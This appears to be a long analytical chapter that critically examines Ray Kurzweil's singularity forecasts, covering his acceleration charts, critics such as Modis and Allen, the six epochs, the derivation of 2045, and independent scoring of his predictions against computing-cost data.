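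A more damaging sequence appears in Kurzweil's 2005 book, as The Kurzweil Library reproduces it. He equates the twentieth century with twenty years of progress at the 2000 rate, then predicts another twenty years' progress in fourteen years and the same again in seven. The historian Michael Bess objects, in *Appendix L*, that this reasoning soon becomes absurd. If the intervals keep halving, 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on add up to 28 years, and progress becomes infinite in 2028. Kurzweil insists that growth will stay finite, so he can't mean the pattern to continue. Under his own rule of doubling every decade, the intervals would be about 12.5, 6.6 and 4.5 years. These shrink more and more slowly, and their total grows without limit, so there is no date at which progress becomes infinite.

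It is also unclear what counts as a year of progress. Kurzweil's examples work well where progress can be counted. In 1990, sceptics noted that a year's work had covered one ten-thousandth of the human genome and expected the rest to take a century or more. With annual doublings, the job takes just over 13 years, and the project did finish on time. But at a conference in 2003, James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, predicted that within fifty years people would have drugs that let them eat as much as they liked without gaining weight. Kurzweil replied that it would take five to ten years, because researchers had already achieved this in mice by blocking a gene. No such drug went on sale in that time, and the weight-loss drugs that became popular in the 2020s work mainly by making people eat less. Testing a drug on people takes years however fast the laboratory work goes, and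 a general rate of progress doesn't account for such delays.

*Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* accuses Kurzweil of cherry-picking by leaving out the plenty of technologies that have broken his law. Airliners, for example, fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. Kurzweil often restricts his precise forecasts to information technology, where the record is much better. But in 2001 he wrote that the law applies to "all of technology", and that broader claim is false.

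### The countdown chart

To show that the acceleration is much older than computers, Kurzweil drew a chart called "Countdown to Singularity". The horizontal axis shows how many years ago an event happened, from billions at the left to ten at the right. The vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next event. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step is a factor of ten. The points lie close to a straight line, from the origin of life, two billion years before the next event, to the personal computer, fourteen years before the World Wide Web.

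To answer any suspicion that he had picked events to fit the line, Kurzweil (2006) explained that he had gathered lists made by people who were not trying to prove or disprove his point, including lists from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The 2005 book plots fifteen such lists together, and the points still follow the line, though in a thicker band. The physicist Theodore Modis had grouped the events on these lists into 28 "canonical milestones", and Kurzweil plotted those as well, with the same result.

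Critics pointed out that almost anything looks straight on a plot with two logarithmic axes. Suppose each event on a list happened between 10% and 90% as long ago as the one before it. The gap after each event is then between 10% and 90% of that event's age, so every point falls in a band less than one factor of ten wide. Kurzweil's chart covers about nine factors of ten, so the band looks like a line and hides large irregularities. The chart shows the first complex cells and the first multicellular organisms as a single point, although hundreds of millions of years probably separated them. It shows the computer and the personal computer as two separate points.

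The slope is not automatic, however, because a list with one event every hundred million years would give a flat row of points. The chart slopes because the lists contain far more events per century near the present. This could be because more happened or just because people remember more. The biologist P. Z. Myers complained that the early events were arbitrary choices and that recent ones were listed because they are familiar. Jürgen Schmidhuber, an AI researcher, found a similar acceleration in his own list of historical events, which seemed to converge on about 2040, but he warned readers not to trust it. He suggested that people may give the same amount of memory to the last decade as to the century before it and the millennium before that. History would then always seem to be speeding up towards the present, which might explain why every age has had prophets of the end.

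Kurzweil's use of fifteen lists answers the charge that he chose the events himself. Combining the lists removes the quirks of individual authors but not a bias they share, and they were all looking back from the same few decades. The lists are also less independent than their number suggests, since two of the fifteen are by Modis himself.

The blogger Kevin Drum, who agreed with Kurzweil that intelligent machines were coming, noticed that the chart stopped about thirty years before the book came out. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), he extended the line to the previous month and found that major inventions should already be arriving about a week apart. Kevin Kelly argued in The Technium that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then.

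For example, suppose two historians, one in 1800 and one in 2000, each list events from 800, 400, 200, 100 and 50 years before their own time.

| Years before the chart | Chart of 1800 | Chart of 2000 | Years to next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 1000 | 1200 | 400 |
| 400 | 1400 | 1600 | 200 |
| 200 | 1600 | 1800 | 100 |
| 100 | 1700 | 1900 | 50 |
| 50 | 1750 | 1950 | 25 |

The two charts are identical. On both, the gap between one event and the next is half the time left until the historian draws the chart, so a week before that date, events are three and a half days apart. Each historian would conclude that history is accelerating toward a climax in his own year.

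The example assumes that people in 1800 would have filled the recent past with events of their own. If the historian of 1800 had to use the other man's list, the last event before 1800 would be in 1600, and his chart would no longer point to the present. Kelly's objection is therefore about how people choose events, and he didn't test it on lists from 1800. Still, it seems very likely that Franklin's contemporaries would have listed eighteenth-century inventions that no modern encyclopedia ranks beside the printing press.

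Kurzweil called the extension "utterly invalid". He told Kelly that a logarithmic axis of years before the present can't run into the future, and that the chart shows only that change has accelerated in the past. A forecast needs a linear time axis, he said, like the one on another of his charts, which shows new communication technologies reaching mass use in less and less time. He is right about the extension, but his objection also means that the chart can't show a countdown, despite its title, and that only the shorter record of modern technologies supports the forecast.

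### Milestones that did not arrive

Modis, whose milestones Kurzweil had borrowed, became one of his most persistent critics. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis accused Kurzweil and his followers of practising a "para-science" that neglects natural laws, exact definitions and estimates of uncertainty. The last complaint seems fair, because Kurzweil gives no error margins for his computing dates. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) describes the law as a trend that Kurzweil treats as proof that the singularity is inevitable, but a trend in past data can't prove that.

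Modis holds that the natural law is logistic growth. In *There Will Be No Singularity*, Modis (2011) claims that every real exponential is the early part of an S-curve. He used this to try to give a meaning to Kurzweil's "knee", although the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had objected, as Kelly did, that an exponential has no knee. Modis argued that growth can look explosive only until it reaches about 13% of its ceiling. By then the S-curve is already 13% below the exponential it started on, and it can grow only by a further factor of about eight. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis therefore concluded that only about one order of magnitude of growth remained after Kurzweil's knee.

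This doesn't follow, because Kurzweil's knee depends on a technology's effects on people's lives, not on its ceiling, and Modis could not have inferred from early data that computing was near 13% of its ceiling in 2005. The computing power that a dollar buys has since risen far more than eightfold.

His test of the milestones is more useful because it compares two forecasts. In 2002 he fitted exponential and logistic curves to the 28 milestones. According to his update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, new milestones should have come in 2008, 2015 and 2018 on the exponential trend, but the next was due only in about 2033 on the logistic trend. That milestone might be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024), first published in 2022, raises the number of overdue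 milestones to five and reports that none has appeared. After 2033, Modis expects the next milestone in about 2078.

Kurzweil's own rule does no better. If fourteen years was the normal gap between milestones when the World Wide Web appeared in about 1990, and gaps halve every decade, there should have been about eight more milestones of that rank by 2022. A sympathetic reader could name eight, perhaps starting with the smartphone and gene editing, but a hostile reader could reject them all, because there is no agreed standard for a milestone and people often recognise one only decades later. Modis's "none" is therefore more a judgment than an observation. AI is also some evidence against his logistic curve, since the systems of the early 2020s are a strong candidate for the advance he expected a decade later.

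Modis also offers a theoretical reason for the slowdown. In a closed system, entropy (roughly, disorder) always increases, while complexity rises at first and then falls as the system approaches equilibrium. Cream in coffee, for example, forms intricate swirls halfway through mixing, but not at the start or the end. Modis argues from the milestones that the universe is now at its maximum complexity. But most of the milestones happened on Earth, which is not a closed system because it receives energy from the sun, and the universe as a whole is far from equilibrium. The analogy also doesn't explain why complexity would peak this century.

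Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US naval research centre, reached an even more pessimistic conclusion in 2005. He took several thousand innovations from a history of science and technology and divided the number in each period by world population. Innovations per person peaked in 1873 and then declined. American patents per person peaked in the early twentieth century. Kurzweil dismissed the list of innovations as arbitrary, a criticism similar to the one Myers made of Kurzweil's chart.

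Huebner's figures are weaker evidence against the law than they seem, because Kurzweil's claim is about the total pace of change. World population more than quadrupled between 1873 and 2005, so innovations per head could fall by half while the total more than doubled. A historian may also leave out recent innovations because their importance isn't yet clear, which is the opposite of the bias Schmidhuber described. But a fall per head does count against the expectation that each advance makes the next one easier. On Kurzweil's account, an inventor in 2005 had far better tools than one in 1873 and should have produced more. Economists later tested this with better data on research productivity.

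### The complexity brake

In October 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves shifted the argument from growth curves to software. They granted that something like the singularity might happen one day, but thought it would take a very long time, certainly beyond Kurzweil's date of 2045. They argued that faster hardware would not be enough, because somebody would have to write programs as capable as a mind. According to the AI Impacts outline, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, the only ways to get such software are to understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or build something equivalent from scratch.

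Allen and Greaves thought that detailed understanding would come too slowly because of what they called the "complexity brake". As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their example of the brain, where researchers find more variation between neurons the closer they look. The extracts in *Existential risk from AI* add that breakthroughs come irregularly and don't arrive when predicted. Allen and Greaves were no more hopeful about building a mind from scratch, because the AI of 2011 was brittle and gave nonsensical answers outside its speciality.

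In *Kurzweil Responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen seemed not to have read his 2005 book, which he had written to answer such criticisms. On software, he cited a planning problem that computers solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000. This shows that software can improve very quickly on a problem that mathematicians have already defined exactly, but nobody in 2011 could define general intelligence that precisely.

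Kurzweil repeated an argument about the brain that he had used against Kelly. He argued that the human genome contains the brain's design and is only 30 to 100 million bytes after compression, so the design must be vastly simpler than the brain itself, with its hundred trillion connections. Myers had objected in 2010 that a genome is not a blueprint, because it produces a brain only through the chemistry of living cells and a long period of development, none of which is written out in the DNA. Kurzweil answered that he wasn't proposing to work out the brain from its genome, only to estimate how much design there was. But the estimate still leaves out whatever the cells and the surroundings contribute.

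Developments in AI have since settled part of this dispute, mostly against Allen and Greaves. The fastest progress after 2011 came from neural networks that learn from examples by adjusting billions of numbers. By the mid-2020s such systems could write working software, translate and discuss almost any academic subject. They still made strange mistakes, but the description of AI as brittle and confined to one speciality no longer held. The builders of these systems lacked the deep scientific understanding of cognition that Allen and Greaves had said was required. Kurzweil's distinction between a simple design and a complicated result also fits them fairly well, because the code that defines and trains a language model can be quite short, while the numbers it learns fill many gigabytes.

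But the progress did not come by the route Kurzweil favoured either. In 2001 he called copying the brain's design "the most compelling scenario" for intelligent software, and in 2005 he expected a detailed understanding of every region of the brain within two decades. Nobody had one by 2025. The complexity brake predicted progress in neuroscience better than the law of accelerating returns did. Kurzweil came closer with a secondary suggestion in the 2001 essay, that computers would learn by reading the world's books and journals. It is still unclear whether Allen and Greaves were right about 2045, because present systems may need discoveries whose timing nobody can predict.

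Hofstadter was among those who changed their minds. In 2007 he compared the books of Kurzweil and Moravec to good food blended with dog excrement, because he could not separate the sensible ideas from the crazy ones. He then thought machines that could rival human minds were probably very far off. In a 2023 podcast interview he said, without endorsing Kurzweil's charts, that the performance of recent AI systems had undermined some of his deepest beliefs. He now feared that machines would soon eclipse people and become as incomprehensible to them as people are to cockroaches.

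## 2005 to 2024: the six epochs and the merger of Epoch Five

Hofstadter feared that machines would leave people far behind. Kurzweil thinks people can avoid this by merging with the machines. He presents the merger as the fifth of six epochs in the history of the universe. He describes the six epochs at the start of his 2005 book, in a chapter that The Kurzweil Library reproduces, and again in the 2024 sequel, *The Singularity is Nearer*.

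Kurzweil sees this history as the evolution of information. It works by what he calls indirection, using the information-processing methods of each epoch to create the next. DNA, for example, can't recognise a predator, but it carries instructions for a brain that can. People then used their brains and thumbs to make machines that do a million multiplications in a second, which a human brain can't do.

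| Epoch | Store of information | What begins the next epoch | Rough start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Physics and chemistry | Atoms and molecules | DNA evolves | A few hundred thousand years after the Big Bang |
| 2. Biology | DNA | Brains evolve | Several billion years ago |
| 3. Brains | Patterns of connected neurons | Humans develop technology | Over 500 million years ago |
| 4. Technology | Hardware and software designs | Technology masters the methods of biology, including human intelligence | About 3 million years ago |
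| 5. Merger of technology and human intelligence | Brains and machines together | The enlarged intelligence spreads into the universe | 2029, in the 2024 version |
| 6. The universe wakes up | Matter and energy everywhere | Nothing further | 22nd century |

The dates for the third and fourth epochs are the usual ones for early nervous systems and stone tools. The date for the sixth comes from a Computerwoche timeline of Kurzweil's forecasts.

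Indirection describes the first four epochs fairly well, but it doesn't imply that people and technology will merge in the fifth. In the earlier steps, the old system created a new one and kept operating underneath it. DNA still builds brains, but it didn't merge with thought or become more intelligent. If the pattern continues, technology will produce a better information processor, which could just as well be a machine with no human part, as in Good's intelligence explosion. Kurzweil therefore needs a separate argument that people will belong to the next stage, and he bases it on nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of molecules.

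### How the merger is supposed to work

Epoch Five depends on machines that match human intelligence. In 2005 Kurzweil expected good software models of the brain by the mid-2020s and a computer that could pass the Turing test by the end of that decade. In this test, judges exchange typed messages with a machine and with people and try to tell them apart.

A machine at that level would have large advantages from the start. Electronic signals travel about three million times as fast as nerve signals. A skull has room for only about a hundred trillion connections between neurons, but a computer can be any size. A machine that has learned French can copy the skill to another machine, whereas a person has to study for years. And machines that can do engineering will have access to their own designs, so Kurzweil expects them to improve themselves in ever faster cycles.

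People would join this merger through nanobots, robots about the size of blood cells. Billions of them would travel through the brain's capillaries and communicate with nearby neurons. They could replace the signals from the senses, so that a person would seem to be inside a virtual world. On a question-and-answer page for *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil adds that the nanobots would connect brains to one another over the Internet and greatly expand human intelligence.

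From then on, each person's mind would have a biological part with a fixed capacity and a nonbiological part that, Kurzweil says, at least doubles in power every year. If the nonbiological part started with a thousandth of the brain's capacity, it would match the brain after ten years, be a thousand times as large after twenty, and a million times as large after thirty. If it started with a millionth, it would reach each of these points ten years later. Kurzweil expected the nonbiological part to predominate in the 2030s.

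This arithmetic is right, but it describes the amount of computing, and a person benefits only from what gets through the connection. Somebody with a phone can already use a data centre full of computers. Doubling the size of the data centre doesn't double how well that person thinks, because they still have to type the questions and read the answers. Kurzweil told Big Think that a device he carried was "almost in my body and brain", but it was still outside him, and the forecast depends on nanobots connecting the brain to computers directly.

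The forecast also combines human-level AI with nanobot connections to the brain, though either could happen without the other. If human-level AI arrives and the nanobots don't, machines could redesign themselves while people stayed as they were, which is roughly Good's scenario. If the brain connections work but AI stalls, the result is closer to what Vinge called intelligence amplification. Kurzweil's merger requires both, and the nanobots must arrive before the machines are too far ahead for it to matter.

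### Why he calls the result human

Kurzweil says that after the singularity there will be no distinction between human and machine, and that future machines "will be human, even if they are not biological". One reason he gives in the chapter from The Kurzweil Library is that civilisation already consists of people and machines together. Another is that the new intelligence will derive from human designs, including what engineers learn by studying the brain. He also argues that trying to go beyond their limits is what makes people human, so a species that goes beyond biology is only doing what humans have always done.

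This is mostly a choice of definition. If descent from human designs is enough, then Good's ultraintelligent machine is human too, even if it has left every living person behind. That won't reassure people who ask what will happen to them. The claim about merging is more substantial, but it weakens as the nonbiological part grows. When that part is a million times the size of the brain, the brain makes up about as much of the whole as 30 seconds does of a year. Philosophers have argued at length about whether a person could survive such a change.

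Kurzweil doesn't expect everyone to merge. He says people who refuse will see the superhuman intelligences as devoted servants, and that serving these people will take only a trivial part of the available intelligence. His fictional character Molly worries about becoming a pet and about using up matter that the machines could put to better use. Kurzweil's own character replies that the whole biosphere contains less than a millionth of the matter and energy in the solar system, and compares keeping it to preserving the rain forest. Molly points out that people haven't preserved the rain forest very well. Her answer seems right, because the small amount of matter and energy needed shows only that the machines could easily keep biological people, and Kurzweil has to assume that they would want to. He does accept that the singularity will also increase people's power to act on their destructive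 impulses.

### What he means by the singularity

Kurzweil mainly defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". This period begins with Epoch Five. But on the question-and-answer page, he calls the merger "just the precursor" to the singularity, which comes when machines that redesign themselves push progress beyond what unenhanced people can follow. The two statements are compatible if the singularity starts gradually and becomes overwhelming in 2045. Even then, someone who says that the singularity has begun could mean either the start or the climax.

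Kurzweil writes that mathematically there is "no discontinuity, no rupture", because growth stays finite. The change would look like a sudden break only to people with today's abilities. Those who had merged with the technology would think faster as it developed, and could keep up.

Kurzweil quotes both Good and Vinge with approval, but his forecast differs from theirs. Good argued that progress would depart from its earlier trend once machines designed machines. Kurzweil also expects machines to design machines, but he thinks this will sustain the existing acceleration, which unaided humans would eventually be too slow to maintain. He writes that ever faster self-improvement is "exactly what is predicted" by his formula for acceleration.

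That would be quite a coincidence. Kurzweil's trends come from a time when humans did the designing, and he expects the new designers to think millions of times faster. They could easily push progress far above the old curve, or fall below it if the remaining problems are hard enough. He gives no reason why faster thinking and harder problems should balance. He opens one part of the chapter with a quotation from the futurist Michael Anissimov, who says self-improvement will probably bring "a fundamental discontinuity", the view Kurzweil rejects.

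Kurzweil's Epoch Five is a detailed version of one of Vinge's four routes to superhuman intelligence, a close connection between humans and computers. The two differ mainly on the role of people. Vinge thought the transition might be very sudden and beyond control, whereas Kurzweil thinks that people will be part of the superhuman intelligence and that he can predict when the transition will happen.

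The definition itself also has a problem. It depends on the pace of change, which by Kurzweil's rule doubles every decade, so progress in 2045 would be about 23 times as fast as in 2000. That would be startling, but it is far short of his own illustrations. In one, scientists who think a thousand times faster than today's do a millennium of work in a year. In another, scientists a million times faster and more intelligent make a century's progress in an hour. (A million hours is 114 years, so this counts only their speed, not their intelligence.) At one doubling per decade, progress would reach the first rate in about 2100 and the second in the 2190s. Kurzweil says only that the pace is doubling every decade "right now", so he might expect the doublings to speed up. But he reaches his figure of 20,000 years of progress this century by assuming that they don't.

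### Where 2045 comes from

The date comes from the price of computing, which Kurzweil expects to improve much faster than technology in general. Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near*, starts with three estimates of how much computing it takes to do the work of a brain. Each takes a small region that researchers have managed to imitate and scales it up:

- Moravec estimated that the image processing in the retina needs a billion instructions a second. The brain is 75,000 times as heavy as that layer of the retina, which gives about 10^14 for the whole brain.
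- The engineer Lloyd Watts put the task of locating sounds at 10^11 calculations a second. It uses at least a thousandth of the brain's neurons, which again gives about 10^14.
- A University of Texas simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8 calculations a second. With 10^11 neurons in the brain, that gives 10^15.

Kurzweil uses a cautious estimate of 10^16 calculations a second per person, or 10^26 for ten billion people. He compares this total with the new computing that the world will buy each year.

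| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second for $1,000 | 10^17 | 10^26 |
| Yearly spending on computing | $1 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Calculations per second added that year | 10^26 | 10^35 |
| Compared with all human brains | Equal | A billion times as much |

In the early 2030s, the computers built in a year would match the computing power of all living human brains. Kurzweil says this is not yet the singularity, because it doesn't expand human intelligence profoundly enough. He chooses 2045 because he expects a year's new computers to be a billion times as powerful as all those brains by then, which he thinks would be a profound enough expansion.

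The multiplication is correct, but the growth in the top row of the table is faster than Kurzweil describes elsewhere. Between the early 2030s and the mid-2040s, the computing that $1,000 buys rises by a factor of a billion, which is 30 doublings in about 13 years. Kurzweil usually speaks of one doubling a year, and at that rate the rise would last until the early 2060s. He does expect the doublings to speed up, but elsewhere in the chapter he says that a billionfold increase takes about 21 years, so the rise would last until the early 2050s.

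Kurzweil probably switched estimates. For the early 2030s he also gives a more optimistic figure of 10^20, which assumes specialised chips and idle computers on the Internet. Rising from there to 10^26 takes a millionfold increase, which by his reckoning takes 15 years and ends around 2045. The 2045 date therefore seems to follow from the optimistic figure, while the comparison with the early 2030s also uses the cautious one. Earlier in the chapter, he predicts that $1,000 of computing will overtake all human brains "by 2050", which is closer to the cautious version. A difference of five to eight years hardly affects the general idea, but it matters if people treat 2045 as a precise result.

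AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, a reconstruction of this argument, asks why the threshold should be a billion. If machines equal to all of humanity appear every year in the early 2030s, it is unclear why that wouldn't already be a profound disruption. Kurzweil doesn't derive the threshold from anything. In the same chapter, he describes the singularity as an expansion of intelligence "by a factor of trillions". By his figures, another factor of a thousand takes eight more years, so that definition would put the singularity in about 2053.

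AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's new computers with all existing brains, when he should count every computer still in use. The correction makes little difference because, if production doubles every year, all the computers ever made add up to only about twice the latest year's output.

Kurzweil's argument has a serious gap, because computing power does not by itself produce intelligence. He illustrates this himself when he discusses how smart a rock is. He estimates that the atoms in a one-kilogram stone change state often enough to perform about 10^42 calculations a second, trillions of times more than all human brains. But the stone does no useful thinking, because this activity is not organised. By the same reasoning, 10^35 calculations a second in 2045 could support a vast intelligence or just process a vast amount of video, depending on the software.

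Kurzweil agrees that hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software for human-level intelligence to arrive about a decade after affordable hardware, because the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling every year. As AI Impacts points out, such growth doesn't show how many years the software will take. Data about the brain could also accumulate without anyone understanding the brain much better.

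Even perfect software for one human mind would not complete Kurzweil's argument. A billion times the computing could run a billion such minds, or one of them very fast, but neither is obviously the same as a mind a billion times as intelligent. If Vinge's half-joking law is right and software improves only with the logarithm of the hardware, each doubling of hardware brings the same improvement, and a billionfold increase is only about 30 doublings. Kurzweil's calculation supports a forecast of how much computing will exist in 2045, but he assumes that intelligence will increase to match.

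### Epoch Six and the speed of light

In Epoch Six, the enlarged intelligence reorganises the matter around it to compute as efficiently as physics allows, then spreads outward. Kurzweil calls this the destiny of the universe. He says the law of accelerating returns holds only until intelligence has nearly saturated the matter and energy nearby, after which further growth depends on reaching new matter.

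In the book's *Epilogue* (2005), Kurzweil estimates that the whole universe could support a vast but finite number of calculations, about 10^90 a second. He allows one speculative exception. If a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence might eventually exceed any finite level, as a function does near a mathematical singularity.

The speed of light is a more immediate obstacle. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so if nothing can travel faster, filling even this one galaxy would take at least tens of thousands of years. As Sandberg noted, exponential growth could not continue under that limit.

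Kurzweil hopes there may be a way around the limit set by the speed of light. He cites a natural nuclear reactor that ran about two billion years ago in what is now Gabon. Two physicists at Los Alamos, Steve Lamoreaux and Justin Torgerson, analysed the isotopes it left behind and concluded that a physical constant called alpha had since fallen by 4.5 parts in 100 million. The speed of light is inversely proportional to alpha, so Kurzweil infers that light may have sped up. The increase would be about 13 metres a second, out of 300 million.

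Kurzweil says that the result needs confirmation and that his forecast of the singularity doesn't rely on it. But he writes that if there are even subtle deviations from the limit, future intelligence "will ultimately harness" them. This doesn't follow, because a natural drift of 13 metres a second over two billion years, if it happened at all, wouldn't show how anyone could cause a larger one. Epoch Six is the least supported part of the scheme, and a reader can reject it without rejecting any of Epoch Five.

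### The 2024 version

Kurzweil kept his two main dates in *The Singularity is Nearer*, 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test and 2045 for the singularity. He wrote that humans were still in the Fourth Epoch, although technology was already producing some results people could not understand. They would enter the Fifth when a machine passed the Turing test.

This condition is easier to meet than one he gave earlier. He had told Big Think that Epoch Five requires both an intelligence equal to ours and the nanotechnology to put it inside people's bodies and brains. In the 2024 version, the epoch of the merger can begin in 2029 even though he expects the brain connections only in the 2030s, so it could run for a few years before anyone merges with a machine.

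He also explains that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the test, since solving any mathematical problem instantly would show that it was not human. By the time a machine passes, he expects it to be far better than the best people in most fields. His bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor on the 2029 date uses stricter rules than most versions of the test.

Kurzweil now places the merger further from the body, with the extra thinking done mainly in the cloud. Virtual neurons there would add layers to the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that handles abstract thought. He argues that more layers would allow people to think more abstractly, in ways they can't imagine now. In Science Friday's interview *'The Singularity Is Nearer,' Says Futurist Ray Kurzweil* (2024), he said that people already use their phones for extra thinking, but that phones are slow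 and it would be better if the answers simply appeared in their minds. He expects this to feel much the same as thinking does today.

The predicted size of the change also differs. In 2005 Kurzweil predicted that the computing added in 2045 alone would be a billion times as powerful as all human brains, which is equivalent to a billion brains for each person. In 2024 he wrote that people will extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045.

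He needed a smaller number because computing had improved more slowly than he expected. In 2005 he estimated that the amount of computing a dollar buys doubled about every year, and in 2024 that it doubled about every sixteen months. A dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing as when the earlier book came out, whereas eighteen annual doublings would have multiplied the amount by 262,000. In the interview he said a dollar now buys 135 billion calculations a second. He also estimated human ability at about a trillion calculations a second, one ten-thousandth of his 2005 figure, though he may have been speaking loosely.

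The table repeats the 2005 calculation using that starting point as the figure for 2023, and again assumes that the world spends a trillion dollars a year. It shows the computing added in 2045 as a multiple of all human brains. These calculations are not Kurzweil's.

| Computing per dollar doubles every | If a brain needs 10^16 | If a brain needs 10^12 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 months | 125 | 1.3 million |
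| 12 months | 5,700 | 57 million |

With the old brain estimate, the result is far below a billion. The world would reach a billion in about 2076 if computing doubles every sixteen months, or in 2062 if it doubles every year. Ten times the spending would raise every figure tenfold, which is still far too little. The new brain estimate does give something like "many millions-fold", especially if computing doubles every year, as Kurzweil still said of the cloud in the interview. So the date of 2045 has stayed the same for nearly twenty years, but the event it refers to is now smaller, and the 2005 derivation no longer supports it.

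Kurzweil nevertheless wrote that events had kept "on schedule" and that the steep part of the curve had begun in the early 2020s. That is a better date for the knee than 2005 by the test he gave Kelly, which was technology's effect on people's lives, because very large numbers of people had begun to use AI directly.

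## 2005 to 2026: Epoch Five against the record

Kurzweil has published hundreds of dated predictions, so other people can check his claim that events have kept to schedule. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he reviewed 147 predictions for 2009 from his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 essentially correct, 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups make up 86% of the total, a figure that still circulates, as in the title of *Ray Kurzweil, The Man Who Predicted the Future (with 86% Accuracy)*, a 2026 Metatrends newsletter by Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with him. Kurzweil also did a count that divided the same book into 108 predictions, and he judged 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* reproduces that count.

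Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted people other than Kurzweil to check the book's forecasts. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he split the forecasts for 2009 into 172 statements. Nine volunteers rated them on a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. A separate group, recruited through a website called Youtopia, rated them much more harshly. In 2020 Armstrong repeated the exercise with 34 volunteers and 105 statements from the book's forecasts about 2019. According to Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*, the volunteers rated 12% true, 12% weakly true, 15% weakly false and 52% false.

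| Who scored | Year forecast | Statements | Right or nearly right | Wrong or nearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, shorter list | 2009 | 108 | 94% | at most 6% |
| Kurzweil, 2010 review | 2009 | 147 | 86% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 67% |

Kurzweil's leniency about dates explains little of the gap. He called a prediction essentially correct if it was only a few years off, because the book gave decades rather than exact years. If those 12 predictions are counted as wrong, his score is still 78%.

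Most of the gap seems to come from how people read the wording. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would have no keyboard, and counted this as correct because MP3 players, cameras and phones are portable computers. He also predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and counted iPods that people wore as pins. A volunteer who thinks of a laptop, or of a chip sewn into a shirt, will mark both predictions as wrong. Commenters on Armstrong's post added that volunteers may not know about the newest products, while Kurzweil may overestimate how widespread they are.

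The score also depends on how the scorer divides the text into predictions. The book forecast intelligent roads for long-distance travel, though it expected local roads to remain mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. If the halves count as two predictions, the score is 50%, even though predicting that local roads would stay mostly conventional is hardly an achievement.

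None of these percentages measures skill directly. A forecaster can raise his score with safe predictions, and predictions that all depend on faster chips tend to succeed or fail together. Armstrong thought that even 30% was far above chance for claims this specific. He is probably right, but nobody has worked out what score to expect by chance.

Which predictions failed is more useful to know than the totals. For 2019, the volunteers unanimously rejected Kurzweil's predictions of a "fully convincing" tactile environment and of phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could mistake them for someone in the room. One commenter thought Kurzweil had overestimated changes in hardware and biology but had done much better on software, with speech recognition and translation arriving more or less when he expected. This counts against Epoch Five, since the merger depends on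 linking bodies to machines.

Some of Kurzweil's admirers reply that the failed predictions are just late. If he is always ten years early, his singularity moves from 2045 to 2055. If everything takes twice as long as he expects, counting from 2005, it moves to 2085. We can't tell from the scores which is right, and there may be no constant delay. His forecasts that most teaching and most meetings would happen remotely were wrong in 2019 and came true in 2020 because of a pandemic.

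### What a dollar of computing buys

Kurzweil considers his computing forecasts the most important. In his 2005 book, he put the doubling time for computing per dollar at about a year, and in 2010 he described its growth as "perfectly smooth". The research organisation Epoch AI measured this growth for AI chips by dividing the total peak performance of the chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by their total cost in constant dollars. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years (90% confidence interval: 1.4 to 2.3 years).

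Three years is a short record, and growth was uneven, at only 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. But Epoch also estimates that Nvidia's GB300, which reached buyers in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which also works out to a doubling every 1.7 years. A 2022 study by Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, covering graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021, found slower growth, with a doubling about every 2.5 years.

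Over the forty years from 2005 to 2045, these differences become enormous.

| Doubling time | Basis | Growth over 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | Kurzweil in 2005 | 1.1 trillion times |
| 16 months | Kurzweil in 2024 | 1.1 billion times |
| 1.4 years | Epoch, fast end | 400 million times |
| 1.7 years | Epoch, central estimate | 12 million times |
| 2.3 years | Epoch, slow end | 170,000 times |
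| 2.5 years | Graphics processors, 2006–2021 | 65,536 times |

At the central estimate, computing in 2045 would be about where yearly doublings would have put it in 2028. The shortfall also shows up in a nearer forecast. In the cautious version of the 2005 argument, a dollar buys 10^14 calculations a second in the early 2030s. Epoch's average for late 2025 is equivalent to about 1.75 × 10^11 calculations with eight-bit numbers, so at a doubling every 1.7 years a dollar would buy 10^14 in about 2041. (The conversion is not Epoch's.)

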